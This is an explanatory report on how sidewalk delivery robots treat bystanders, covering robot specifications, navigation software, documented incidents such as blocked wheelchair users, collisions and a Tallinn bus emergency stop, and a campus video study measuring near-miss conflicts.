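# How robots in public space should treat bystanders, and how to check that they do

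## What happens when a robot meets someone who never agreed to meet it?

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries food, groceries or parcels along sidewalks and over crossings, usually at about walking speed. Many US laws call it a "personal delivery device". It shares the sidewalk with people who already use it, and nearly all of them have no part in the delivery. Roboticists use the term social navigation for moving to a goal among people without making their experience worse. City councils face the same problem when they decide whether to allow the robots. The robot also has a legitimate task, because a customer is waiting for the order, and it would never deliver anything if it gave way to everyone indefinitely.

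A bystander is a person who meets a robot in public space without being its user, customer or operator. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "incidentally co-present persons" for people who come across a robot without intending to interact with it. Bystanders include cyclists, drivers and passengers as well as pedestrians. In October 2026, standing passengers on a Tallinn bus fell when their driver braked for a robot (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*).

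A customer chooses to use the robot, can track it in an app, gets a notification when it arrives and opens its lid with an on-screen button. A bystander gets no notice that a robot is coming and can't look up where it is headed. The same person can be a customer and a bystander on the same day. Bystanders may also contribute to the business without buying anything, because they make up much of the audience for advertisements on passing robots. Serve Robotics (2026), a US operator, reported that advertising made up nearly half of its food-delivery revenue in the second quarter of the year. Nobody asks bystanders for their consent first, and people dispute whether a city council can give it on behalf of everyone who walks there. Chicago's City Council approved that city's trial in 2022, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the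 website of GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania.

### The machines

Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* describes a 2017 Starship robot in the collection of London's Science Museum. The robot is 569 mm wide and 697 mm long, weighs 25 kg with its flagpole, carries up to 9.1 kg and travels at about 6 km/h. Without the flag, it is 571 mm high, roughly level with an adult's knee. Avride's robots in Jersey City are similar in weight and speed, at up to 55 lb (25 kg) and 5 mph (8 km/h), and are over four feet tall with the flag, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource center for walking and cycling.

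Newer models are often faster or larger. Serve Robotics' third-generation robot can reach 11 mph (18 km/h), according to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). In February 2026, Coco Robotics, another US operator, launched a model that can leave the sidewalk for streets and bike lanes where the law allows. It travels there at up to 13 mph (21 km/h), much faster than on the sidewalk (Jones, 2026, *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). Yu and colleagues report that small delivery robots weigh from 20 kg, which a person could lift, to 250 kg, as much as three adults.

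Starship has the largest fleet, which Starship Technologies (2026) put at more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries in June 2026. The company also announced that it would leave US university campuses and move over 1,200 robots to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States. Its robots will therefore probably pass a larger share of people who have never ordered from one, since many people on campuses have. Other firms are replacing Starship on campuses. Avride, which worked on four campuses last year, is adding 21, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), and its 125 robots at Ohio State University typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, or 12 each. Coco says it has 1,000 robots in the United States and Europe, according to TechRepublic's *Delivery Robots Hit Streets Backed by Niantic’s Pokémon GO-Era Mapping*. Cartken and Robot.com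 are among the smaller operators.

These totals all come from the companies, and not every robot in a fleet is on the street. Serve had deployed more than 2,000 robots by August 2026, but an average of only 792 made deliveries each day in the second quarter, including the indoor robots it runs in hospitals. Each active robot was available for about 12 hours a day. Starship, Serve and Coco together report about 6,000 robots, but the number a pedestrian could meet on any one day is lower, and nobody publishes it for all three.

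Road-going delivery vehicles are heavier and faster than sidewalk robots. The R2, an older model from the US company Nuro, is 1.1 m wide and 2.74 m long, with a gross weight of 1,150 kg and a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h). At that speed it has roughly 1,500 times the kinetic energy of a fully loaded Starship robot at walking pace. Nuro fitted it with a front panel that absorbs energy if it hits a pedestrian. Companies are still introducing road-going vehicles. Robotics & Automation News' *Minimal launches autonomous delivery vehicle built in London* (2026) describes a compact one due for road trials in 2027. On a road, lanes and signals settle most questions of who goes first. Sidewalks have few such rules, and Yu and colleagues point out that people in unmarked shared space rely on social norms to signal what they intend and to guess what others will do. A slow, light robot can still trip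 someone or knock a frail person down, but its collisions are usually milder than a car's, so giving people room and keeping them comfortable is a larger part of treating them well.

### One encounter, step by step

For example, a robot might meet a person on a sidewalk with 1.8 m of clear width. The robot is 0.6 m wide, close to the width of the Starship robot in the museum, and robot and person each stay 0.1 m from their own edge of the sidewalk. That leaves 1.0 m for the person and the gap between them and the robot. The gap is 0.5 m for a walker 0.5 m wide, and 0.3 m for a wheelchair user 0.7 m wide. These are round numbers, and real sidewalks can be much wider or narrower.

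Suppose a walker and the robot are 10 m apart and heading toward each other, the walker at 5 km/h and the robot at 6 km/h. The gap closes at about 3 m/s, so they would reach each other in a little over three seconds. If the robot were moving at Serve's top speed of 18 km/h, they would have about a second and a half. In that time the robot's software repeats the same cycle many times. Coco Robotics (2026) describes the cycle in its new model as perceiving the surroundings, anticipating movement, planning a route and executing the maneuver, and mobile robots in general follow much the same order.

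The robot must first detect the person. Coco Robotics' *Ultra Low Cost Purpose Built Autonomous Vehicles* explains how software combines visual detail from cameras with depth from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to build a three-dimensional picture. Starship's museum robot also has ultrasonic sensors. Operators combine sensors so that one will detect what another misses, but several can fail together. In an article republished by GRASP Lab, Serve's chief executive said three sensors had failed at once when a robot hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the lab's university, added that clean glass is harder to detect than dirty glass. People are easier to detect than glass, but a robot cannot make room for someone it has not detected. Privacy measures can also limit what a robot sees. According to the Science Museum Group, Starship's cameras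 look only up to knee height while the robot is moving, to protect customers and passers-by. A camera with that view would miss a turned head or a white cane held high.

The software then tracks each person from one camera frame to the next, because a single frame shows where someone is but not how fast or in which direction they are moving. When two people cross paths, or one walks behind a parked van, the software can lose track of a person or confuse one with another, which makes its estimates of where they are going briefly wrong.

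The software uses the tracks to predict where each person will be over the next few seconds. The simplest method assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. That works for our walker until she turns toward a shop door. It also ignores that she is watching the robot and may change course because of it, which is how two pedestrians end up dodging to the same side. Things other than motion matter too. To pass politely between two people standing on a sidewalk, a robot would need to know whether they are talking to each other.

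The planner, the part of the software that chooses the next movement, then compares options such as carrying on, slowing down, shifting toward the edge or stopping. It often does this with a cost function, a formula that adds up what the robot should avoid, such as delay and closeness to people, with a weight on each. The engineers may also add hard constraints, limits the planner may never cross, such as a minimum distance from any person. Much of how the robot treats bystanders depends on these weights and limits. If the weight on delay is high relative to the weight on closeness, the robot will take the 0.3 m gap beside the wheelchair user at speed, whereas a low relative weight will make it slow down or wait. Braking systems can add another layer of protection, and Serve lists autonomous collision avoidance and emergency braking among its robots' safety features.

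Sometimes a robot has no acceptable option. In Jersey City, NJDOT BPRC photographed a robot at a curb cut blocked by an illegally parked car. The robot had stopped while its software evaluated whether the route was still feasible. In such cases, many companies can bring in a remote operator, a person elsewhere who watches through the robot's cameras and can help or steer. Serve Robotics says this typically happens at intersection crossings and in conditions the robot cannot navigate. Companies differ in how much they rely on remote operators. Avride says its robots need no continuous oversight, and Coco presents its new model as a move from human guidance to full autonomy. Human involvement does not guarantee safety either, since a remote operator at Coco chose the route that took one of its robots into another Chicago bus shelter. A bystander usually cannot tell whether software or a person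 is in control.

### Three interests that come apart

Bystanders have at least three separate interests when they meet a delivery robot, though people who argue about these robots often treat them as one. The first is not being hurt. The second is keeping their own path and pace instead of having to give way by stopping, squeezing to one side or stepping off the curb. The third is not being made uneasy, for example by a close pass or by a machine whose next movement they can't guess.

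A robot can satisfy the first and violate the second by standing still. On the illustrative sidewalk, suppose it detects a wheelchair user coming down the middle and halts at its own edge. Nobody is in danger, but the robot reaches 0.7 m into the sidewalk and the near side of the wheelchair is 0.55 m from the same edge. They overlap by 15 cm, so the wheelchair user has to steer around the robot. A person walking down the middle would overlap it by only 5 cm and could clear it by turning a shoulder. Stopping is a natural default for a cautious engineer, but here it leaves bystanders to do all the avoiding, and those who need more width have to move further.

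A robot can make people uneasy without hitting them or making them move. If the walker is already at the far edge and the robot passes at 18 km/h with half a meter to spare, she may flinch. A robot that follows a slow walker at a steady distance, waiting for a chance to overtake, can also make her uneasy.

People can also be comfortable around a robot that imposes on them or puts them at risk. Yu and colleagues describe a field study in Tallinn in which people reacted well to delivery robots on snowy sidewalks, and some stopped to free robots that were stuck. Those people were safe and apparently content, but they gave up their own time to help a company make a delivery. A man reading his phone can feel at ease beside a robot whose sensors have missed him. A survey that finds people relaxed around robots therefore doesn't establish that the collision risk is low, and a record without accidents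 is little evidence of how many people had to step aside to prevent them.

The robot's task competes with all three. An operator could satisfy them almost completely by having the robot wait in a driveway until the sidewalk was empty, but that would ruin the service. An executive at Starship Technologies told Axios that the business depends on how many deliveries each robot makes, and compared 15 a day all year with 12 or 13 a day for the six or seven months that a campus is busy. Starship says its cost per grocery delivery is $3 to $4 lower than a conventional courier's. Every pause for a bystander slightly reduces that cost advantage.

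### What researchers mean by social navigation

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) is the most explicit attempt to combine the two sides in one standard. It defines a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its navigation goals while modifying its behavior so that "the experience of agents around the robot is not degraded or is even enhanced". "Agents" includes other robots as well as people. The definition grew out of a 2022 symposium to which researchers had brought a range of competing definitions. It records what a large group of roboticists think such a robot should aim for, and is not a finding about what bystanders want.

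The group breaks the aim into eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that others can tell what the robot is trying to do), politeness, social competency (following social and legal norms), understanding other agents, proactivity (taking the initiative to prevent or resolve a problem) and responding appropriately to context. They treat the first seven as objectives that the robot should optimize alongside its main task, with context determining how much each one matters. In their example, a hospital robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, so politeness matters less than making the delivery. A robot delivering a burrito has much less reason to put the delivery ahead of politeness. The group also suggests that a delivery robot should arguably keep farther from people than a robot guide does.

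Of the bystander's three interests, safety and comfort each have their own principle, but not having to give way is split among others. Parts of it fall under politeness, which includes not cutting people off, and social competency, which includes conventions about which side to pass on. The principle of proactivity complicates it further, because a robot that always defers can itself cause delay. Francis and colleagues compare this to a four-way intersection where all the drivers wait because each is being cautious. They suggest having a robot at an elevator invite the person to enter first, which is faster than stopping silently.

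The definition also doesn't specify what to compare the bystander's experience with. Even a careful robot is slightly worse than an empty sidewalk for a wheelchair user who has to move over by 15 cm. The robot may still be an improvement on the car trip it replaces, and Serve's chief executive uses this comparison to argue that robot deliveries make Chicago safer. But the wheelchair user still has to move over, while the benefit of one fewer car goes mainly to people on or near the road, who may be different people.

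## What has gone wrong between delivery robots and bystanders?

Delivery robots have blocked wheelchair users, knocked down a parking attendant, collided with a cyclist and made a bus driver brake so hard that passengers fell. The causes include stopping or yielding in the wrong place, reversing without warning, entering a road user's path and failing to detect glass. In one case, a group of robots clogged a sidewalk.

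Most of the evidence comes from news reports, videos and company statements. An operator's admission that its own robot malfunctioned is fairly safe to accept, because the company had little to gain from inventing it. The two most serious injuries, to the parking attendant in Arizona and the cyclist in New Jersey, have led to lawsuits, and some of the plaintiffs' claims are still unproven.

### Stopping and yielding in the wrong place

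On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing four lanes of Forbes Avenue in her power wheelchair, heading for the curb cut, the short ramp from the road to the sidewalk. A Starship robot was standing on it. In an essay excerpted by NCDJ (2019), a center for disability journalism, she wrote that the robot did not cross with the other pedestrians and did not move as the walk signal ran out. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the road. She reached the sidewalk by climbing the curb beside the ramp, which jolts her painfully and can leave her stuck halfway up.

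Ackerman described the encounter on Twitter, and the university paused its robot trial less than two hours later, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). A Starship spokesman apologized and said the robots should wait behind the curb ramp, but an error in the map of that intersection had put this one in the wrong place. He said the company had corrected the map and was checking its other intersections.

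Starship also said in a statement to The Spoon, a food technology site, that it had reviewed the footage and "confirmed that Emily was able to access passage onto the sidewalk". This could mean that the ramp was passable, which would contradict Ackerman's account, or only that she got onto the sidewalk somehow, which nobody disputes. The footage could show whether the ramp was passable.

If the mapping explanation is right, the robot trapped Ackerman in the road because it was waiting for a safe moment to cross at the spot its map gave it, and it need not have misjudged her to do so. In a tweet that Food On Demand reproduced, Ackerman warned that if the signal ends before the robot has sensed a safe time to cross, it stays on the ramp, and anyone who needs the ramp has to stay in the road with the traffic.

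The robots were back by Friday of the same week. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that Starship had changed its maps to leave more space at crossings and that people would supervise the renewed testing. Ackerman had already said she doubted a robot could wait anywhere without causing this kind of problem. Her doubt is reasonable, because a robot that waits behind the ramp is still on the sidewalk. Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at the university, said a robot in the middle of the sidewalk had blocked her earlier the same day, and a third, Alisa Grishman, had reported being unable to get past one earlier that month. The fleet had only about 25 robots. Starship said it had completed "positive and thorough" testing with disability organizations, including Guide Dogs and the Royal National Institute for the Blind, but this had not been enough to prevent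 the problem.

Girma (2020), a disability rights lawyer who walks with a guide dog, described a milder standoff. She hoped the robot in front of her would recognize her as a pedestrian and move away, but it stayed where it was, and her dog, which had not been trained for robots, sat down. A sighted person can see which side of a stationary robot has more room, but someone who relies on a dog or a cane may first have to work out what the obstacle is and whether it is about to move.

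On September 12, 2025, a Serve delivery robot in West Hollywood, California, repeatedly got in the way of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding his mobility scooter while recording on his phone. "Everywhere that I moved, it blocks," he said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, which republished a *Los Angeles Times* article. The robot then crossed the sidewalk in front of him and braked, and he ran into it. He said his scooter had been malfunctioning since.

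Serve examined the incident and largely confirmed that account. It said the robot's system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving them right of way had instead made the robot impede Chaney. Moments later, as Chaney was accelerating to get around it, the robot sensed a pedestrian close by and stopped completely, which Serve called its "fail-safe state".

Serve's statement does not explain how a system designed to yield could do this. One plausible explanation is that the robot and the rider kept dodging to the same side, as two pedestrians sometimes do. The robot predicts that the scooter will keep left and moves right to make room. The rider has already decided to go right, so the robot updates its prediction and moves left, but by then he has changed his mind too. Each move is meant to give way, but it brings the two closer, and the rider can easily mistake this for deliberate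 blocking. Chaney said the movement "seemed really intentional".

The video had more than 26 million views in under two weeks. Chaney received death threats, and some online commenters accused him of staging the crash for money. Serve's own findings make it hard to believe that staging explains why the robot was in his way, but they don't establish whether he could have braked in time. Chaney said he had no plan to sue and wanted Serve to set up an accessibility council.

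### When a stop is the hazard

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it enters a harmless state when something goes wrong. For a mobile robot, that state is usually standing still. A stationary robot can't run anyone over, and it can stop without predicting what people will do next. A fail-safe stop, in which the robot halts in place when it is uncertain or someone is close, protects people from the robot's movement but doesn't account for where they are going or for the cars behind them.

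Stopping isn't automatically the safer choice for a robot crossing someone's path. Suppose a scooter is traveling at 6 km/h, or about 1.7 m/s, and its rider needs one second to react. The scooter covers 1.7 m before the brakes come on, so if a robot crosses the rider's path and halts 1.5 m ahead, the scooter will hit it. Now suppose that the robot is 0.7 m long, the scooter is 0.7 m wide and the robot is halfway across when its software detects the danger. If the robot carried on at 6 km/h, it would clear the path in about 0.4 seconds. The scooter would travel only 0.7 m in that time, so they wouldn't collide. These figures are illustrative, not a reconstruction of Chaney's crash, and carrying on has its own risk, since the rider might swerve in the same direction.

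Where the robot stops matters as much as when it stops. Within days of Chaney's collision, someone filmed a Serve robot blocking a Los Angeles fire truck that was responding with its emergency signals on. Pedestrians can get around a robot waiting on a wide sidewalk in a step or two, but if it stops in front of a fire truck, it can delay help for someone several streets away.

Railroad crossings are the extreme case. In January 2026 a hardware failure left a Coco robot stuck on train tracks in Miami, where a passenger train destroyed it, according to *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. Nobody was hurt. A freight train ran over a stranded Starship robot in Oregon in 2022, according to *Starship Technologies*, the AI Incident Database's list of incidents involving the company. The Miami robot stopped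 because its hardware failed, not as a precaution, but an obstacle on the track is equally dangerous to a train either way. Human drivers learn not to enter a crossing until they can see room to leave it, and that rule matters even more for a robot that may halt at any moment.

### A sudden reversal

In September 2023 a Starship robot knocked over Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old attendant at an Arizona State University parking garage. The incident became widely known a year later through 404 Media's article about the police report, *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. According to the report, the robot ran into her after "abruptly changing direction" and began to drive away, then reversed again and headed toward her while she was still on the ground.

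Perez has since sued Starship, as KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported in July. She alleges that the robot crossed in front of her and then reversed into her as she walked behind it. Her account fits the police report on the change of direction but differs on the injury. The officer recorded a cut on her arm, whereas Perez says doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, which her lawyers say has left her with lifelong impairment. Both can be true, since an officer at the scene can see a cut but not a fracture. She would still need medical evidence that the fall caused the fracture.

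Some retellings go beyond the police report. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, wrote that the robot had allegedly rammed Perez repeatedly as she tried to get up. The passage of the report that 404 Media quoted describes the robot approaching her a second time but does not mention a second impact.

KYMA's report contains no explanation from Starship of why the robot reversed. An attorney the station interviewed said Arizona law requires a person to monitor such robots remotely, so it is important to find out whether anyone was watching or steering at the time. Stepping behind a vehicle that has just gone past is normally a sensible way to keep clear of it. A driver who backs up usually gives some warning, such as white reversing lights, and can be expected to look first. If a small robot can change direction without a signal, a pedestrian who reasonably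 assumed it would keep going has almost no time to react.

### Entering a road user's path

Conor Shannon broke his shoulder and injured his head when he collided with an Avride delivery robot while cycling in Jersey City, New Jersey, according to News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (May 11, 2026). He remembers being in mid-air but nothing after that. A witness, Sarah Ahern, said the robot had pulled into the street directly in front of him.

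Shannon hired a lawyer to sue Avride and Uber. Avride declined to discuss the crash because of the legal action, but said that it programs its fleet to follow traffic laws strictly. Ahern's account is useful because she had no stake in the outcome, but one witness to a fast event can't tell whether the robot misjudged Shannon's speed, failed to detect him or was following a remote operator's instructions. Shannon's lawyer said that this might be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone. If Perez's allegation about her spine is correct, a delivery robot seriously injured her more than two years earlier.

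In the most complicated case, a robot that Starship operates for the delivery company Bolt entered a crossing at Luise and Tehnika streets in Tallinn against a red light, at about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026. A city bus driver saw it and braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. The municipal bus company, Tallinn Transport, said up to nine people were injured, and The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, classes the injuries as minor. The bus still hit the robot and pushed it across the roadway, and a camera on the bus recorded the impact (Kaper, 2026, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*).

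Starship accepts that its robot misread the signal. It blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. These conditions could plausibly confuse a camera, because a bright display near a signal can hide the signal's color or be mistaken for it, and software can mistake the cars' green light for the pedestrians' when the two appear side by side. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, and announced software changes.

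Starship's explanation covers why the robot treated the crossing as open, but not why it went ahead with a bus so close. A person who misreads a light will usually still notice a bus coming and stay on the curb. Tallinn Transport said that the bus driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. The robot might have failed to detect the bus or assumed that it would stop, and those two faults need quite different remedies.

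The sudden braking of a heavy bus injured the passengers. None of them had touched the robot, and many probably couldn't see it. A sidewalk robot's low weight and speed don't protect people when the energy comes from someone else's vehicle. Shannon's case is similar in that a slow machine can throw a cyclist hard because of the cyclist's own speed. Once a robot leaves the sidewalk, its predictability matters to everyone who may have to brake or swerve for it.

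Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports an earlier collision in the same city, Tallinn. In April 2020, a delivery robot struck the right wheel of a turning bus, but nobody was hurt. The same fault may lead a robot to hit the side of a bus or to make a bus brake, and how much harm results can depend on whether passengers are standing.

Road-going delivery vehicles could cause far worse injuries because of their weight. A recent crash in Tallinn is partly comparable, although it involved a taxi carrying a passenger. On July 23, a taxi from the company Bliq, driven remotely by an operator about 15 km away, collided with another car, without injuring anyone, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. Police said the operator had stopped at a red light and then driven through the intersection, where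 other traffic hid the taxi from a vehicle in the bus lane. A human driver can therefore make much the same mistake as the delivery robot's software, and a camera feed does not solve the problem of a blocked view. But Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver, fully responsible for the taxi, so it was at least clear who had to answer for the crash.

### Robots that hit bus shelters

On Sunday, March 22, 2026, a Serve robot drove into the side panel of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighborhood, shattering the glass over itself and the sidewalk. Two days later, a Coco robot broke a shelter in Old Town. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) lists no injuries from either crash. That was partly luck, because people wait in bus shelters with their backs to the glass.

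Serve said that all three of its sensor systems had failed to detect the wall. Backup sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. Clean glass is transparent to a camera, and much of a lidar's laser light passes through it too, so two sensors that back each other up well when detecting a pedestrian may both miss a glass panel.

In the same week, Coco confirmed its own crash and said it was investigating the cause. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, which republished a *Chicago Tribune* article, reports that Coco's head of safety called the crash rare and isolated. He or she also pointed out that the robots reach only about 5 mph (8 km/h), though that was enough to break the shelter. Bayard Elfvin, whose construction company's security camera recorded the West Town crash, said the robots didn't really bother him and had some issues to work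 out.

Serve later changed how its robots operate near bus shelters and updated their perception software and hardware, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026). Special behavior near shelters is a sensible stopgap, since a map can mark glass that a robot's sensors miss. It helps less with shop fronts, glass doors and other transparent surfaces that aren't on the map.

### A crowd of robots

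On August 31, 2026, a woman running in Chicago's Lincoln Park neighborhood filmed a cluster of Coco robots on the sidewalk and wrote, "Run route was crowded this morning." The video drew complaints from residents about robots crowding space that pedestrians need, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Coco apologized and said a deployment error had made several robots reroute at the same time when leaving their station to begin the day, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

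As far as the reports show, this incident did less harm than most of the others, but its cause lies outside any single robot's encounter with a person. A robot 0.6 m wide leaves room for a wheelchair on a 1.8 m sidewalk, but three side by side leave none, even if each drives slowly, keeps its distance and gives way correctly. A fault in the software that dispatches robots can therefore block a sidewalk even when each robot treats people correctly, and can do so in many places at once if a company uses the same software across its fleet.

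### What operators did afterwards

A driver who hits someone has to stop, and bystanders expect the same of a robot, but in several of these cases the robot moved on. After the Jersey City crash, according to Ahern, the robot blinked its illuminated eyes and tried to turn and finish its delivery. She held it back with her leg while she photographed it, and then it drove on. The robot in Arizona started to drive off after knocking Perez down, and a video from West Town shows the Serve robot, with glass falling from its lid, edging away from the broken shelter.

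The bus company and Starship disagree about what the robot did after the collision in Tallinn. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), a report for Estonia's public broadcaster, says the robot left before the police arrived. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," a Tallinn Transport official said. The bus company said that leaving an accident without meeting the legal obligations may be an offense. Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes. If so, the robot at first behaved much as a careful driver would, because stopping in the middle of the junction could have caused a second crash. But several minutes may not be long enough for the police to arrive or for injured passengers to find out who operates the robot. A member of Tallinn Transport's management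 said the police would have to establish what had happened.

A robot may leave after injuring someone because software built to complete deliveries normally resumes the route once the way is clear. The software may not register a fall or a collision as a reason to wait. The injured person still needs to know who is responsible and how to reach them, and may need someone to call for help. A robot that cannot do this by itself has to hand the matter to a person quickly.

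Operators also control much of the evidence. Their robots record video and log their own movements, while bystanders often have no record of their own. Starship gave police the robot's video after the Arizona incident. But according to the AI Incident Database, it refused to release footage of a robot hitting the front bumper of a car waiting at a light in Frisco, Texas, in June 2020. In Pittsburgh, the company used footage to support its version of events. There may be good reasons not to publish such recordings, since they can show other passers-by, but an injured person shouldn't have to rely on the operator's description of them. Independent recordings helped in West Hollywood, West Town and Tallinn, where a phone, a security camera and a bus camera captured what happened. Serve and Starship gave specific technical causes in all three cases. The recordings may not be the reason, but they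 made a simple denial impractical.

Offers of compensation have sometimes been clumsy. After Perez's fall, a Starship employee asked police for her contact details so that he could offer the company's insurance information and "promo codes" for its takeout deliveries. The insurance information was useful, but the promo codes treated her as a dissatisfied customer when she had been injured while working in a garage. In Chicago, a 33-year-old man said that he had tripped over a Serve robot in the fall of 2025 while trying to catch a bus, and had needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said that he had walked away with no visible marks, but added that the company had later processed a claim for him. Neither the claim nor the report that he walked away shows whose account is right.

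Damage to property was easier to settle. Chicago held Serve and Coco responsible for the cost of the two bus shelters, and workers had replaced the glass by Wednesday of that week. The following month, Serve apologized for the crash in an advertisement on the West Town shelter its robot had smashed.

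## How often do conflicts happen, and who bears them?

The collisions in Tallinn, Jersey City and Arizona show what can go wrong between a delivery robot and a bystander, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. That would require a count of harms and a count of the trips, miles or encounters over which they occurred. News reports cover some of the harms, but there is little public data on trips, miles or encounters.

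Two robot fleets can be equally safe per encounter with a pedestrian but have very different collision rates per delivery. Suppose one company has made 100,000 deliveries downtown, where a robot passes 60 people on each delivery, and another has made 3 million in quiet suburbs, where it passes two. Each fleet has passed 6 million people. If each has had three collisions with pedestrians, their rates per encounter are the same, but the first company's rate per delivery is 30 times as high.

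Operators publish fleet sizes and delivery totals. Starship's total rose from 500,000 deliveries at the start of the 2020 academic year to 3 million by February 2022, according to figures cited in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022). Delivery totals don't show how far robots travel, since a delivery can cross a campus or a town and robots also travel empty. Serve's figures for active robots and available hours come closer to measuring exposure, though a robot can be available while it stands outside a restaurant. None of these figures includes how many people a robot passed or how many of them had to step aside. Operators could probably estimate both, since their software has to track the people nearby.

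The count of harms is also incomplete. Trudy Perez's fall in Arizona became widely known only a year later, and someone who steps onto the grass to let a robot by usually tells nobody. Researchers who want to measure how often conflicts happen therefore have to observe robots in public spaces.

### A week of video on one campus

The most detailed observations come from Northern Arizona University, where Starship had run a fleet of 30 robots since 2019. Gehrke and colleagues put cameras about ten feet up on poles at ten busy sites and recorded for five days in the fall of 2021. They reviewed the 187 hours of footage from mealtimes and breaks between classes.

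Gehrke and colleagues scored each encounter by post-encroachment time, the seconds between one party leaving a spot and the other arriving there. If a walker reaches a spot two seconds after a robot has left it, the post-encroachment time is two seconds. Traffic engineers use the measure because crashes are too rare to study directly, and a small value suggests that one nearly happened. The study counted encounters with a post-encroachment time of up to five seconds, classing those at 1.5 seconds or less as dangerous conflicts and those above 1.5 and up to three seconds as moderate ones. Two researchers checked each clip that contained a robot and left out cases where someone had approached the robot on purpose.

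That left 201 interactions: 169 with pedestrians, 23 with cyclists and nine with other path users, such as e-scooter riders. Pedestrians and cyclists were involved in 40 dangerous conflicts and 66 moderate ones. The totals for each site also include two dangerous conflicts and one moderate one involving the other path users.

These numbers have changed slightly in retelling. MacGregor and Young, in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, report 40 dangerous near misses with pedestrians and 60 moderate-risk interactions, and say the robots were to blame in most cases. The original study reports 66 moderate conflicts, and two of its 40 dangerous ones involved cyclists. The closest it comes to assigning blame is its finding that the robot reached the shared spot first in 57% of interactions. Gehrke and colleagues say whoever arrived first initiated the conflict, but a robot that arrives first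 may have cut someone off or may simply have been ahead.

A more serious discrepancy concerns the 12 pedestrian encounters with a post-encroachment time of zero. Northern Arizona University's press release, *Got robot delivery?*, describes all 12 as collisions. Based on the research report, however, a time of zero could also mean that part of the person's body was directly above the robot, as when someone steps over it. There could therefore have been anywhere from none to 12 actual collisions. The team's journal article, *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions*, uses the same week of video, so it doesn't count as a second study.

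Gehrke and colleagues also counted the robots and pedestrians that crossed one edge of each camera's view. The average site had about 16 robots and 400 pedestrians an hour. If the 187 hours were spread evenly across the sites, the cameras recorded about 3,000 passages by robots and 76,000 by pedestrians. This gives a rough rate of one dangerous conflict for every 75 robot passages, or one for every 2,000 pedestrian passages. The true rates would be somewhat lower, because the count missed people and robots that entered from other sides. The sites were also among the busiest on campus, so these rates would not hold for a robot's whole route.

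The number and severity of interactions depended heavily on location. The site with the most pedestrians, about 975 an hour on a path 19 feet (5.8 m) wide, had 11 interactions between robots and pedestrians, three of them moderate or dangerous. A site with a quarter as many pedestrians but three intersecting paths had 55, 30 of them moderate or dangerous. It also had more than twice as many robots, which explains part of the gap. In the team's statistical model, interactions were more severe when the robot arrived first and less severe when the robot and pedestrian met head-on, probably because people could see the robot coming.

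"Dangerous" may be too strong a word for many of these encounters. The 1.5-second limit comes partly from research on cyclists and turning cars in Montreal, and Gehrke and colleagues concede that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. At 4 mph (6 km/h), a robot covers 2.7 m in 1.5 seconds, and pedestrians in a busy corridor cross each other's paths with smaller gaps all the time. But the measure misses some serious problems. If a robot stops on a curb ramp and blocks a wheelchair user, there is no gap to record because the wheelchair user never reaches the ramp.

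Planners are already using these results. Tan and Guan calibrated a simulation to the 201 interactions and ran more than 5,250 scenarios to help cities decide whether robots need their own sidewalk space. Data from one week among students may therefore influence decisions about streets used by very different people. Tan and Guan also describe all 201 interactions as encounters between robots and pedestrians, although 32 involved cyclists or other path users.

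### Who moves out of the way

People did much of the avoiding in Arizona. Of the 169 pedestrians, 113 took evasive action, 105 of them by swerving. The robots gave way too, mostly by stopping. Judging from the published totals, the robot stopped completely about half the time when a person reached the shared spot first. In the 28 dangerous conflicts where the robot arrived first, half of the pedestrians did nothing. Some may have judged that the robot would clear their path, but others may not have seen a machine less than two feet tall.

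A much smaller study in West Hollywood, *Navigating Shared Space* (Marohn, 2025), found a similar pattern. Marohn recorded 25 encounters between pedestrians and Serve robots. Eleven people veered (two by more than 3 m), five stopped or slowed down, and nine carried on as before. Marohn also reports stronger reactions on narrow sidewalks and to fast or head-on robots, but 25 encounters are too few to support such comparisons. The people on video had been told about the recording, which may have affected how they walked.

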